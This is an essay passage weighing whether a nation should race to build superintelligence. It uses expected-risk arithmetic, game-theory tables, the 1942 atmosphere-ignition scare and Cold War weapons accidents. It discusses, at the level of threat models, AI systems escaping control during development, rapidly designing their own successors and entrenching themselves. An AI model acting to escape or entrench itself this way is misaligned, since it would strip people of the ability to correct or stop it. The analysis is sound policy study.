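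Some philosophers put such a regime in the same class as extinction. Nick Bostrom counts a disaster as existential if it permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential, even if people survive. On that view, a permanent tyranny might have a *D* close to 1.

The case for a high *D* therefore depends mostly on permanence. Totalitarian governments have fallen because they lost wars, because a dictator died and his heirs quarrelled, or because soldiers would not fire on a crowd. A government with obedient AI and no foreign rivals might have little to fear from any of these. To last, however, it would have to keep its AI systems obedient indefinitely and pass them on to successors who shared its aims. People might recover from a tyranny that had looked permanent, which they could not do from extinction.

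The calculation can include this doubt. Suppose that a permanent tyranny would be 0.9 times as bad as loss of control, and one that lasted a few generations 0.1 times as bad. *D* is then 0.3 if the rival's rule has a 25% chance of being permanent, and 0.5 if the chance is 50%. In the worked example, a supporter of racing who accepted these values would have to show that the chance of permanent rule was nearly 50%.

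Loss of control may be hard to reverse even if people survive. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that people may have only one chance to control a population of AI systems that rapidly design their own successors, since people who lost control could not go back to a safer arrangement. An entrenched AI system would also have some of the advantages of an entrenched dictator and, unlike a dictator, would not be mortal.

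### Capture from within

A nation can win the race and still end up under a dictator of its own, because whoever controlled the winning system could also use it to take power at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that the controller might be a company, a project leader or one part of the national security establishment.

Most coups need the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would also have to be capable of refusing, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. It would have to follow constitutional or moral principles that took priority over its operators' instructions. Deciding on those principles is partly a matter of political philosophy and law, and a secret project working to a deadline has little room for either. Katzke and Futerman are unsure whether a superintelligence could be compatible with democracy, and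 they suggest that if it couldn't, "enlightened despotism" may be the best available outcome.

The break-even rule has to include the risk of domestic tyranny. Suppose, in the example, that this risk is 3% with care and 8% with racing, and that a domestic tyranny would be as bad as a foreign one. Racing then lowers the total risk of tyranny from 23% to 13%, a reduction of 10 percentage points instead of 15. The threshold for *D* rises from 0.47 to 0.7.

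A supporter of racing could fairly reply that careful development also ends with somebody in charge of a very powerful system. That is why only the five-point difference affects the threshold. She could add that citizens have a better chance of recovering their freedom from their own government than from a foreign one, because they share a language and a constitution with the people who run it. This has generally been a good reason to prefer home rule, but it is weaker if the government no longer needs its citizens as soldiers, police or taxpayers.

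### Who bears the risk

So far *D* has measured the disaster from the point of view of the nation considering a race, but other people would choose different values. A Kenyan who expects to live under the influence of whichever country wins might think that a Chinese victory would be worse for her than an American one, but only by 0.2. An American race that follows the worked example adds 7 points to her risk of dying or living under an uncontrollable AI system, in return for a benefit worth 3 points (0.2 × 15).

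The American race is worse still for a Chinese citizen who fears American domination. It adds the same 7 points to her risk of loss of control and also raises the chance of the American victory she fears, so no positive value of *D* could make the race good for her.

None of these people has agreed to the risk. American voters can remove a government that races, although they would need to know about the race first. Foreigners have no vote, and people not yet born can't object to a decision that may prevent them from existing. Nobody would have consented to Chinese domination either, so lack of consent doesn't decide between the two risks. But it supports putting the burden of proof on the government that proposes the new danger, and it counts against using only one nation's value of *D*. Katzke and Futerman accept that human survival matters more than American national security from the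 perspective of humanity as a whole. Their case for cooperation doesn't require states to take that perspective, which the political scientist Nathan Sears argues they usually fail to do.

### Estimates that change the answer

Small changes to the probabilities can reverse the result. Each row below changes one figure in the worked example. In each pair of percentages, the first is the risk of loss of control and the second is the risk of rival domination.

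| Assumption | Racing | Care | Racing passes only if *D* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15%, 5% | 8%, 20% | 0.47 |
| Haste adds little risk | 10%, 5% | 8%, 20% | 0.13 |
| Haste adds a lot of risk | 25%, 5% | 8%, 20% | 1.13 |
| The rival steals the leading model | 15%, 15% | 8%, 20% | 1.40 |
| A careful nation usually loses | 15%, 5% | 8%, 40% | 0.20 |
| Racing provokes the rival | 15%, 25% | 8%, 20% | No value is enough |

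Someone who thinks haste adds only 2 points to the risk of losing control should favour racing even if she considers foreign rule a fairly minor disaster by comparison. Someone who thinks it adds 17 points should oppose racing even if she considers the two outcomes equally bad. The figures in the table are invented, but both people could find experts to support them.

The rule depends on differences between risks, so someone can be very pessimistic about AI and still favour a race. Suppose she expects a 50% chance of loss of control if AI is developed carefully and 52% if there is a race, because she thinks nobody knows how to control such systems and a few more years would hardly help. By her estimate, racing adds 2 percentage points to the risk, while a more optimistic person who accepts the original example thinks it adds 7.

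Expert opinion is therefore less helpful than one might hope. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the rest put the chance lower. The survey's figure for power-seeking AI doesn't measure the chance of losing control, since a system could seek power and fail to get it. Hendrycks and colleagues are much more pessimistic about one scenario. They think that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI systems take over AI research at full speed with today's safeguards.

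That last judgment comes closest to what the rule requires, because it is about a particular way of developing AI. The survey answers are forecasts of what will happen overall, including each respondent's guess about whether countries will race, so they can't show how much of the danger a government could avoid by slowing down. They are also three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

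In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States accepts a 10% chance of losing control to remove a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence first. The example sets *D* at 1, which treats Chinese dominance as equally bad as loss of control. If China were certain to become dominant by building superintelligence first, the United States would do better to hold back at any *D* below 0.5.

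But part of the 20% is the risk that China will lose control of its own system. If that risk makes up half of the 20%, the danger of a runaway AI is 10% whether or not the United States builds one. Building it removes the danger of Chinese dominance without making a runaway AI more likely, so it is the better choice for any positive *D*. The case for building first is stronger when the rival is more careless.

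The example offers only two choices, but a government would normally have others. If it could build the system more slowly, with a 5% chance of losing control and a 4% chance that China would win in the meantime, the total would be 9% even with *D* at 1, which is still less than 10%.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The scientists who built the atomic bomb briefly thought they faced a similar choice. In 1942, a group of physicists met at Berkeley to study whether a bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to fuse others until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton.

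Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan (2023) published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Bethe thought that Teller was quickly convinced, and that Oppenheimer was too after he returned from seeing Compton.

Compton's account comes mainly from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She quoted him as saying that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". According to Buck, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of ignition was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

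There are reasons to distrust this account. Buck had no scientific training, and Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which makes it unclear how much of the interview took place. This casts more doubt on the interview than on the sentiment, because Compton's memoir is decent evidence of what he thought, at least when he wrote it.

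The threshold is more doubtful. Bethe denied that there had ever been one, saying that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities." The number also differs between retellings. Buck's text, as quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, gives three in one million, while Horgan gives one in three million.

Bethe seems to have grown more certain over time. Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction in the air or sea "very well taken", and *Time* reported that he told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1991, he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense". Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* that before the first test in July 1945 ignition "could not be deemed impossible". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whose comments Horgan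 includes, suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern had remained in 1945.

Teller and two colleagues set out the detailed case that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in a 1946 report. They made assumptions that favoured a fire and still found that the burning air would always lose more energy than it could use to keep burning. At the most dangerous temperature, the losses were only about 1.6 times the usable energy, a margin they found uncomfortably small. But that temperature was tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they were considering. Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and that group got essentially the same answer.

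If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it implies a very low *D*. Suppose he believed the bomb would reduce the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points. By the break-even rule, he should have accepted an ignition risk of up to *D* times 10%. A limit of three in a million would mean the end of mankind was about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. Perhaps he thought so, if he was counting everyone who might ever live, but he may equally have picked a very small number because he expected the calculated risk to fall well below it.

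Compton and Oppenheimer kept working while the physicists calculated. They could safely carry on because the danger would arise only when a bomb exploded, and that was years away. In a race to superintelligence, building may not be so clearly separate from testing, since a system could escape during development.

The Allied physicists also overestimated the danger of a German bomb. Russell, in *Has man a future?*, agreed that a Nazi victory would have been an appalling disaster, but German physicists had doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and Germany spent the money on rockets. The Allied physicists could correct their mistake about the atmosphere with known physics. They could not calculate how far the Germans had got, just as nobody can calculate whether an AI system will stay under control.

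### "Better dead than red"

During the Cold War, many people in the West took the opposite view to Compton's. Their slogan "better dead than red" meant that nuclear war was preferable to Communist rule. In 1958, the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated this in the *New Leader*, an American magazine. Russell argued that Communist domination would be a lesser evil than a war that might end the human race, because earlier tyrannies had ended and people who survived one could hope for something better. Hook replied that survival was not the highest value and that people who would do anything to stay alive would end up betraying everything else. He also denied that the West had to choose. If it was clearly willing to fight, it could probably avoid both war and surrender, but announcing that it would rather surrender would invite the Soviet Union to make demands.

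Russell had been less cautious earlier in the nuclear era, when, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, he proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. He could have become more cautious without changing his mind about Communism. Before both sides had large arsenals, a nuclear war would have been dreadful but would hardly have threatened the whole species, so the same *D* could have supported opposite policies at different times.

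Each man's argument is weaker when applied to AI. Russell relied on the hope that tyranny would pass, but a regime that AI kept in power might not. Hook relied on deterrence, in which a government that threatens war may never have to fight because its opponent can see the danger and back down. But racing to build a system it can't control puts a government at risk whether or not its opponent backs down, and there is no reason to expect the government's resolve to deter the system.

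The slogan also leaves out the question of consent. Others may admire a person who chooses for himself to die rather than live under a dictator, but an official who acts on the same preference makes that choice for several billion people, many of whom would choose differently.

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the double-digit risk that such officials might accept in an AI race with Compton's limit of three in a million, and say that governments should stay close to his figure. They place the ignition scare after Germany's defeat, when there was no longer a risk of Nazi victory to weigh against it. The scare's earlier date strengthens their contrast, since Compton would then have been refusing to gamble with humanity while the Nazis still controlled most of Europe.

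His figure would be extremely hard for an AI developer to meet. Physicists could show that burning air loses energy faster than it can spread the fire, but nobody can yet give a comparable proof about a superintelligent system. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers can't run repeated large-scale tests of runaway AI research without risking the disaster they are testing for. Taken literally, the limit would forbid building such a system until somebody found a much better way to measure the risk.

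A government that accepts a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI system also has to consider what happens if its rival accepts the same risk. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to a global game of Russian roulette. If two countries each build a system with an independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%. With three countries it is about 27%, although no government has accepted more than a 10% risk from its own system.

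## Whether restraint helps if the rival races anyway

A supporter of racing can admit that haste is dangerous and reply that the danger will come whatever her own country does. If China is going to build a superintelligence recklessly, American restraint won't stop that system from escaping, and if it doesn't escape, restraint will have left China free to use it to dominate everyone else. This is probably the best reply to the objection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a nation should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless.

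An invented example shows how strong the reply can be. Suppose that China is certain to race, and that whoever builds the first superintelligence either loses control of it or dominates the world. If the United States stops altogether, China wins, with a 20% chance of losing control and an 80% chance of domination. If the United States races, each country has an even chance of winning, and the added haste raises the winner's risk of losing control to 30%, so the chance of Chinese domination falls to 35%. By the break-even rule, racing is then the better choice if Chinese domination would be more than about 22% as bad as loss of control.

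But a country can keep its safety constraints without stopping development. Suppose that if the United States developed AI carefully, it would win a quarter of the time, with a 10% risk of losing control when it did, and that China would win the rest of the time, with its 20% risk. The total risk of loss of control would be 17.5%, and the risk of domination 60%. Racing instead would raise the risk of loss of control by 12.5 points and lower the risk of domination by 25, so it would be the better choice only if domination were more than half as bad as loss of control.

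Both comparisons assume that the United States can't affect whether China races. If it can, whether restraint helps depends on what game the two countries are playing.

### Two games

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to reconstruct the view of people who favour racing. In the tables below, the first number in each pair is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. Only the ranking of each country's payoffs matters, not their size.

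| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This table fits only if each government believes that winning alone would be better than mutual restraint (4 against 3), so it must expect to control what it builds and to finish without provoking a war. It must also believe that a two-sided race is better than being the only one to hold back (2 against 0). If it believes both, racing is its best move whatever the other side does.

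Katzke and Futerman think a different game, the trust dilemma, fits better:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a country that races alone gets a payoff of only 2, because it may lose control of its AI system, come under attack or lose its own democracy. Each side does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. The supporter is still right that a country should race if it knows its rival will, but neither country has a reason to start racing.

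Holding back can be a country's best choice even if its rival will probably race. If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back has an expected value of 10*p* and racing has an expected value of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

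That conclusion depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a country, racing alone 2.9, a two-sided race 2 and holding back alone 0. This is still a trust dilemma, but now a country should hold back only if it is more than 95% sure its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint. They are right about the type of game, but if the preference is mild, restraint would require almost perfect verification.

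### Whether fear changes the game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the first game into the second by changing three payoffs. They lower the payoff for a two-sided race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation and deterrence would limit the risks.

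The first step, about catastrophe, doesn't change the game, because a state that expects its rival to hold back still gets more by racing. Fear of a dangerous contest is therefore not enough to produce a trust dilemma. Each state has to fear what would happen if it won.

The paper's tables understate its case because they count the catastrophic risks only against a two-sided race. This is odd, since a misaligned system could also take over from a country that was racing alone. If the payoff for racing alone had also lost a point, it would have fallen to 2 by the second step, and the result would already have been a trust dilemma, without any credit for the benefits of cooperation.

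If a government thinks that a two-sided race would be even worse than domination by its rival, it should hold back even when the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than an adversary's victory, but they set the point aside. It would directly answer the supporter's reply. But if both governments felt this way and each would still like to win alone, they would be playing a third kind of game, chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one government were known to hold back in this situation, its rival would have a reason to keep racing.

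Fear on only one side doesn't prevent a race. If the United States has the payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last step and China has those from the original prisoner's dilemma, China races whatever the United States does. The United States would much prefer mutual restraint, but it can see that China will race, so it races too and gets 1 instead of 0. The same thing happens if both governments are afraid but each believes that the other isn't.

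Katzke and Futerman exclude the case where a rival races anyway by assuming that both states are rational and well informed, but in practice one government may fear the danger while the other does not. It is not obvious which government would be unafraid, given that Trump has called the danger a hoax. A frightened government has good reason to show its rival the evidence that frightened it, though it would be unlikely to share an ordinary military secret.

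### Is China racing?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a national AI plan. It reports that some of the people promoting the idea of a race since then have sought government contracts or looser regulation.

In 2025 the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined public rhetoric, investment and the concentration of resources, and concluded that none of these supported the view that China was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite him, add that skilled people were still moving between the two countries and that developers were publishing many leading models for anyone to download. They would expect both to stop in a real race.

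More recent sources suggest the same thing. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but wanted to use AI, and were working on everything from chips to applications. In a June Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Hass (2026) described the race as an oversimplification of two different strategies.

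Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that China isn't racing. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so they may be trying to win despite spending less.

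Chris McGuire makes perhaps the best-informed case that China is racing. He led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration held talks with Beijing about AI. He says the American side sent technical experts to discuss safety, but the Chinese side wanted to discuss export controls. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports that he concluded China's first priority was catching up with the United States and that it would not negotiate about safety in good faith.

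There are other reasons to worry. In the spring of 2026, Dario Amodei estimated that Chinese models were six to twelve months from matching Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself. China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, according to an Atlantic Council expert quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that China could become competitive once its leaders recognize the importance of AGI, and he never claimed that it was already racing at full speed. If he is right, China's present priorities offer little reassurance, especially since a government that plans its industry centrally might change them quickly.

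McGuire's evidence shows that China wants to catch up, not that it wants to build superintelligence first regardless of safety. Any government would raise export controls in a meeting with the country that had imposed them. The evidence supports the claim that China might race, but the supporter's reply depends on the much stronger claim that China will race whatever the United States does. An American race is also one of the things most likely to persuade China to race.

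### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Before their September summit in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had just held a dialogue on AI. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to talk again by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

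Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

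The next day Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and then added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports that when NBC asked what he meant by having guardrails on a minimal basis, he said they had not gone into definitions.

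VOA notes that neither government put the military agreement in a written statement. More than a week after the meeting, neither had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Even a detailed version of the agreement would do little about a race to superintelligence. A rule that a person must approve a missile strike doesn't slow a training run or stop a system from escaping during a test. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the United States had to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

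The talks are more useful as evidence about the rival. In public, at least, Xi has asked for more coordination on safety than Trump has been willing to offer. Xi may be insincere, since the country that is behind gains most if everyone slows down. Trump drew that conclusion in September, saying "they want to stop our progress because we're leading", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

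But a self-interested motive doesn't rule out an agreement, and may even make one easier to reach, because a country that expects to lose a race has a good reason to want it called off. To find out whether Xi means what he says, an American government would have to propose limits that inspectors could check. Until one does, it can't reasonably claim that China left it no choice.

### Less harmful ways to meet the threat

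Even a race that reduced the total danger would have to meet the necessity condition. The most obvious less harmful measure is an agreement with inspections. Katzke and Futerman discuss research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why such agreements are rare. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its other military secrets. That balance is easiest to strike when a technology's military and civilian forms look different and the technology isn't widely used in the economy.

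AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would yet depend on it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

I find this too optimistic. The companies closest to building superintelligence also sell AI to the public. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or train a new model. Inspectors on site might be able to tell, but they would also be close to many secrets. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would get harder if developers learned to train models across many smaller sites or with much less computing power. Verification may therefore be most practical in the next few years, which is a reason to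 start negotiating soon.

Opponents of racing disagree about how much enforcement is needed. Katzke and Futerman think states would need very little once their leaders understood the danger, since cheating would be against their own interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to small violations, and they admit there are few concrete proposals beyond measures such as severe economic sanctions. This disagreement reflects the difference between the two tables. In a trust dilemma, inspections may be enough because they show each side that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat even if it trusted the other, so penalties have to make cheating unattractive.

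The United States and China set a modest precedent when they issued one statement on AI and nuclear weapons, despite Beijing's long reluctance to discuss its nuclear posture. The statement followed slow, often halting dialogue that people outside government kept going across administrations of both American parties, according to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*. Some AI companies also want limits. Anthropic has said the world would benefit from a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development, the Center for American Progress reports.

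Deterrence has an advantage over an agreement because it doesn't require the rival's goodwill. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If a state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project secretly, then attack it openly with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. No state would try, because each would expect this response. The threat would apply to an American project as well as a Chinese one, so a government that adopted this policy would have to stop racing itself.

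Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have several doubts about the plan. A well-defended project might resist sabotage and cyberattacks, which would leave only missiles. A state might bomb the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the right one. Deterrence also works only if every government already believes that its rivals are frightened enough to attack. At best, it would delay the danger, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and smaller, less conspicuous projects would eventually become dangerous.

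Nobody can yet say whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to start a nuclear war. Until somebody can, deterrence is a doubtful example of a *less harmful* alternative. It is better suited to a case where a rival is clearly close to building superintelligence and refuses to stop.

Export controls slow the rival without requiring the United States to drop any safety constraints. Bessent says that China is ordering few of the advanced chips it may still buy while it tries to make its own, and that it is probably many years behind. But Washington tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach risks a conflict and undermines progress towards a global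 safety framework. Relying on the controls may therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The remaining option is for the leading country to do its safety work alone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the effect on the race would be so small that it isn't clear whether it would help or hurt. That may be true of cheap precautions, but safety work also has to include the ability to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of finding out when a system has become too dangerous, and a developer who can't risk pausing gains little from knowing this.

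Whether the United States can pause without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead. The low end of Amodei's estimate is six months. A three-month safety test would use up half of that, and a rival might well catch up during a second or third test. In September, however, Trump put the lead at a year or more. If he is right, the United States could test a new system for three months and still be at least nine months ahead.

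## How Cold War crash weapons programmes harmed their own side

A three-month safety test shortens a country's lead by three months. Whether that is a serious loss depends on what the country would otherwise achieve in that time. The Cold War offers some evidence, because American and Soviet leaders both ran weapons programmes that they thought could not wait, and several of these injured people on their own side. The injuries were not always due to haste, since the programmes were also secretive and often careless.

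### Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for American bombs. Workers irradiated uranium fuel in a reactor, left it to cool, and dissolved it to extract the plutonium. Cooling mattered because dissolving the fuel released iodine-131, which gets into milk and collects in the thyroid gland. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a long wait is a very effective safeguard. About 65% is left after five days, about 5% after five weeks, and less than a millionth after six months.

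Hanford's first reactor started up in September 1944. According to the National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions*, the urgent demand for plutonium led the plant to process fuel after only a few days of cooling. This was the main reason 685,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped between 1944 and 1947. The *HTDS Guide*, from the federal Centers for Disease Control, also attributes the releases to a lack of filters. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident released 15 curies, according to *CD Summary*, an Oregon health bulletin. Hanford later extended the cooling time to about six months.

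It is unclear how many people the iodine hurt. CancerNetwork's *Hanford I-131 Releases Did Not Increase Thyroid Cancer Risk* reports that a CDC study found about the same rate of thyroid disease at every level of exposure. The study could have missed a small effect, but its result makes Hanford a weaker example than the size of the releases suggests.

During the war there was a case for hurrying, since an extra month of cooling would have delayed the first plutonium by a month. But most of the releases came after November 1944, when the project's scientists learned how little progress Germany had made. The case became very weak after Japan surrendered, because no other country had a bomb until 1949 and longer cooling would have interrupted the supply only once, after which plutonium would have come out as fast as before.

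Secrecy kept people living near the Hanford site from protecting themselves against its radioactive releases. The government made documents about the releases public only in 1986, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*. One of the releases, the "Green Run", was deliberate.

The financial cost is clearer than the medical harm. The Department of Energy estimates that cleaning up its 15 remaining sites will cost more than half a trillion dollars and could take until 2122, according to *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Hanford alone has about 55 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, according to Legis1. The government's estimate of its total environmental liability rose from $212 billion in 1997 to $666 billion in 2024. In 1990 Congress set up a scheme to compensate uranium miners and people who had lived downwind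 of the Nevada test site.

Haste accounts for only part of the cleanup bill, which covers decades of weapons production and research. GAO has long criticised the Department of Energy's management, and thinks setting Hanford's remaining low-activity waste in a kind of concrete could save up to $210 billion.

### Mayak

The Soviet Union opened a plutonium plant, Mayak, in the Urals in 1948, and soon ran out of space for the most radioactive waste. The managers kept production going instead of stopping it until workers had built more tanks, and poured the waste into the Techa, a slow, swampy river that supplied many villages with water. *Beyond Chernobyl*, a report on Russian nuclear accidents, puts the releases between 1949 and 1951 at 111 petabecquerels, or about 3 million curies.

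Nobody began measuring the villagers' exposure until 1951. The dumping went on until 1952 and caused several outbreaks of radiation sickness in villages downstream, according to *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012). *Beyond Chernobyl* says that the authorities moved about 10,500 people over the next 11 years, while a report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency mentions several thousand people from around 20 villages.

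Haste was plainly a cause here, but pausing would have been risky. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 and had reason to fear an enemy with many more. Even if the dumping was necessary, it could have moved the villagers first, or at least told them to stop drinking the water, without losing any plutonium, though it would have lost some secrecy.

The 1957 explosion at Mayak, known as the Kyshtym accident after a nearby town, had a different cause. According to Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events*, staff shut down a faulty cooler on a waste tank in 1956 and decided that the tank would be safe without it. They kept adding waste until the following April. Water evaporated, leaving a layer of explosive salts, and on 29 September a spark from monitoring equipment set them off. The blast released about 20 million curies of radioactivity,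 of which 2 million drifted downwind.

There were no immediate casualties, but the environmental group Bellona (2017) reports that the fallout reached more than 200 towns and villages and exposed 272,000 people, and that the authorities evacuated few of them. Moscow suppressed the details for nearly three decades.

Staff had at least nine months to repair the cooler, so the accident looks more like the result of negligence than of haste. A plant under less pressure might have taken the tank out of service sooner, but that would hardly have weakened the Soviet Union.

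### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers had predicted a yield of five to six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but it yielded 15. Lithium-6 made up 40% of the lithium in its fuel. The designers had expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute little, but it produced extra fuel for the reaction.

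The fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation, in *Castle Bravo*, a history for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The particles were larger and heavier than expected, so they fell sooner, while still extremely radioactive. Children on Rongelap played in the powder, according to a document from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. American forces evacuated the island two days after the test.

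The United States governed the Marshall Islands as a United Nations trust territory and had accepted responsibility for the islanders, though they were not American citizens. The fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* includes embassy telegrams about the damage to relations with Japan, discussions of compensation for Japan and the Marshall Islands, and decisions to delay the islanders' return to Rongelap because it was still unsafe.

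It is hard to blame the yield on haste. More time might have allowed more measurements of lithium, but scientists who don't suspect an error may not use extra time to look for it. Failing to evacuate the nearby atolls beforehand is harder to defend. Moving a few hundred people for some weeks would have required very few resources and protected them even though the prediction was wrong.

### The Nedelin disaster

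In 1960 the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, the R-7, was slow to fuel, which left it vulnerable to attack. Its replacement, the R-16, used propellants that ignited on contact with each other. Work on it was ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*. Then Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the rocket forces, decided to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

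According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the crew fuelled the missile on 23 October, and fuel began to leak at more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers judged acceptable. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of membranes in the fuel lines, after which the missile could stay fuelled for no more than two days. There was no procedure for draining it, and draining would have made it useless for another launch attempt. The commander of the test range later claimed that his team had proposed draining it anyway, but that his superiors had refused. Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war.

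The next day, technicians worked on the fuelled missile, running several tests at once. Nedelin, who had taken calls from the Kremlin about when it would fly, sat on a chair less than 20 metres away. Safety rules required nonessential staff to leave, but the officers in charge could not enforce them against their commander. About 250 people were near the missile when somebody reset a switch that was in the wrong position. The second-stage engine fired and burned through the full tank below it.

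The official records add up to 92 dead, including Nedelin. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* gives a range of 60 to 150. Officials at first refused to tell the hospital which secret chemical had poisoned the survivors, and the government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. The missile's chief designer survived because he had gone for a cigarette with two colleagues, who apparently hoped to persuade him to delay the launch.

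A few weeks later, an American Titan I missile blew up in California and hurt nobody. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* points out that the US Air Force limited who could go near fuelled rockets. The Americans were in the same arms race, so the race did not force Nedelin to put a crowd around his missile.

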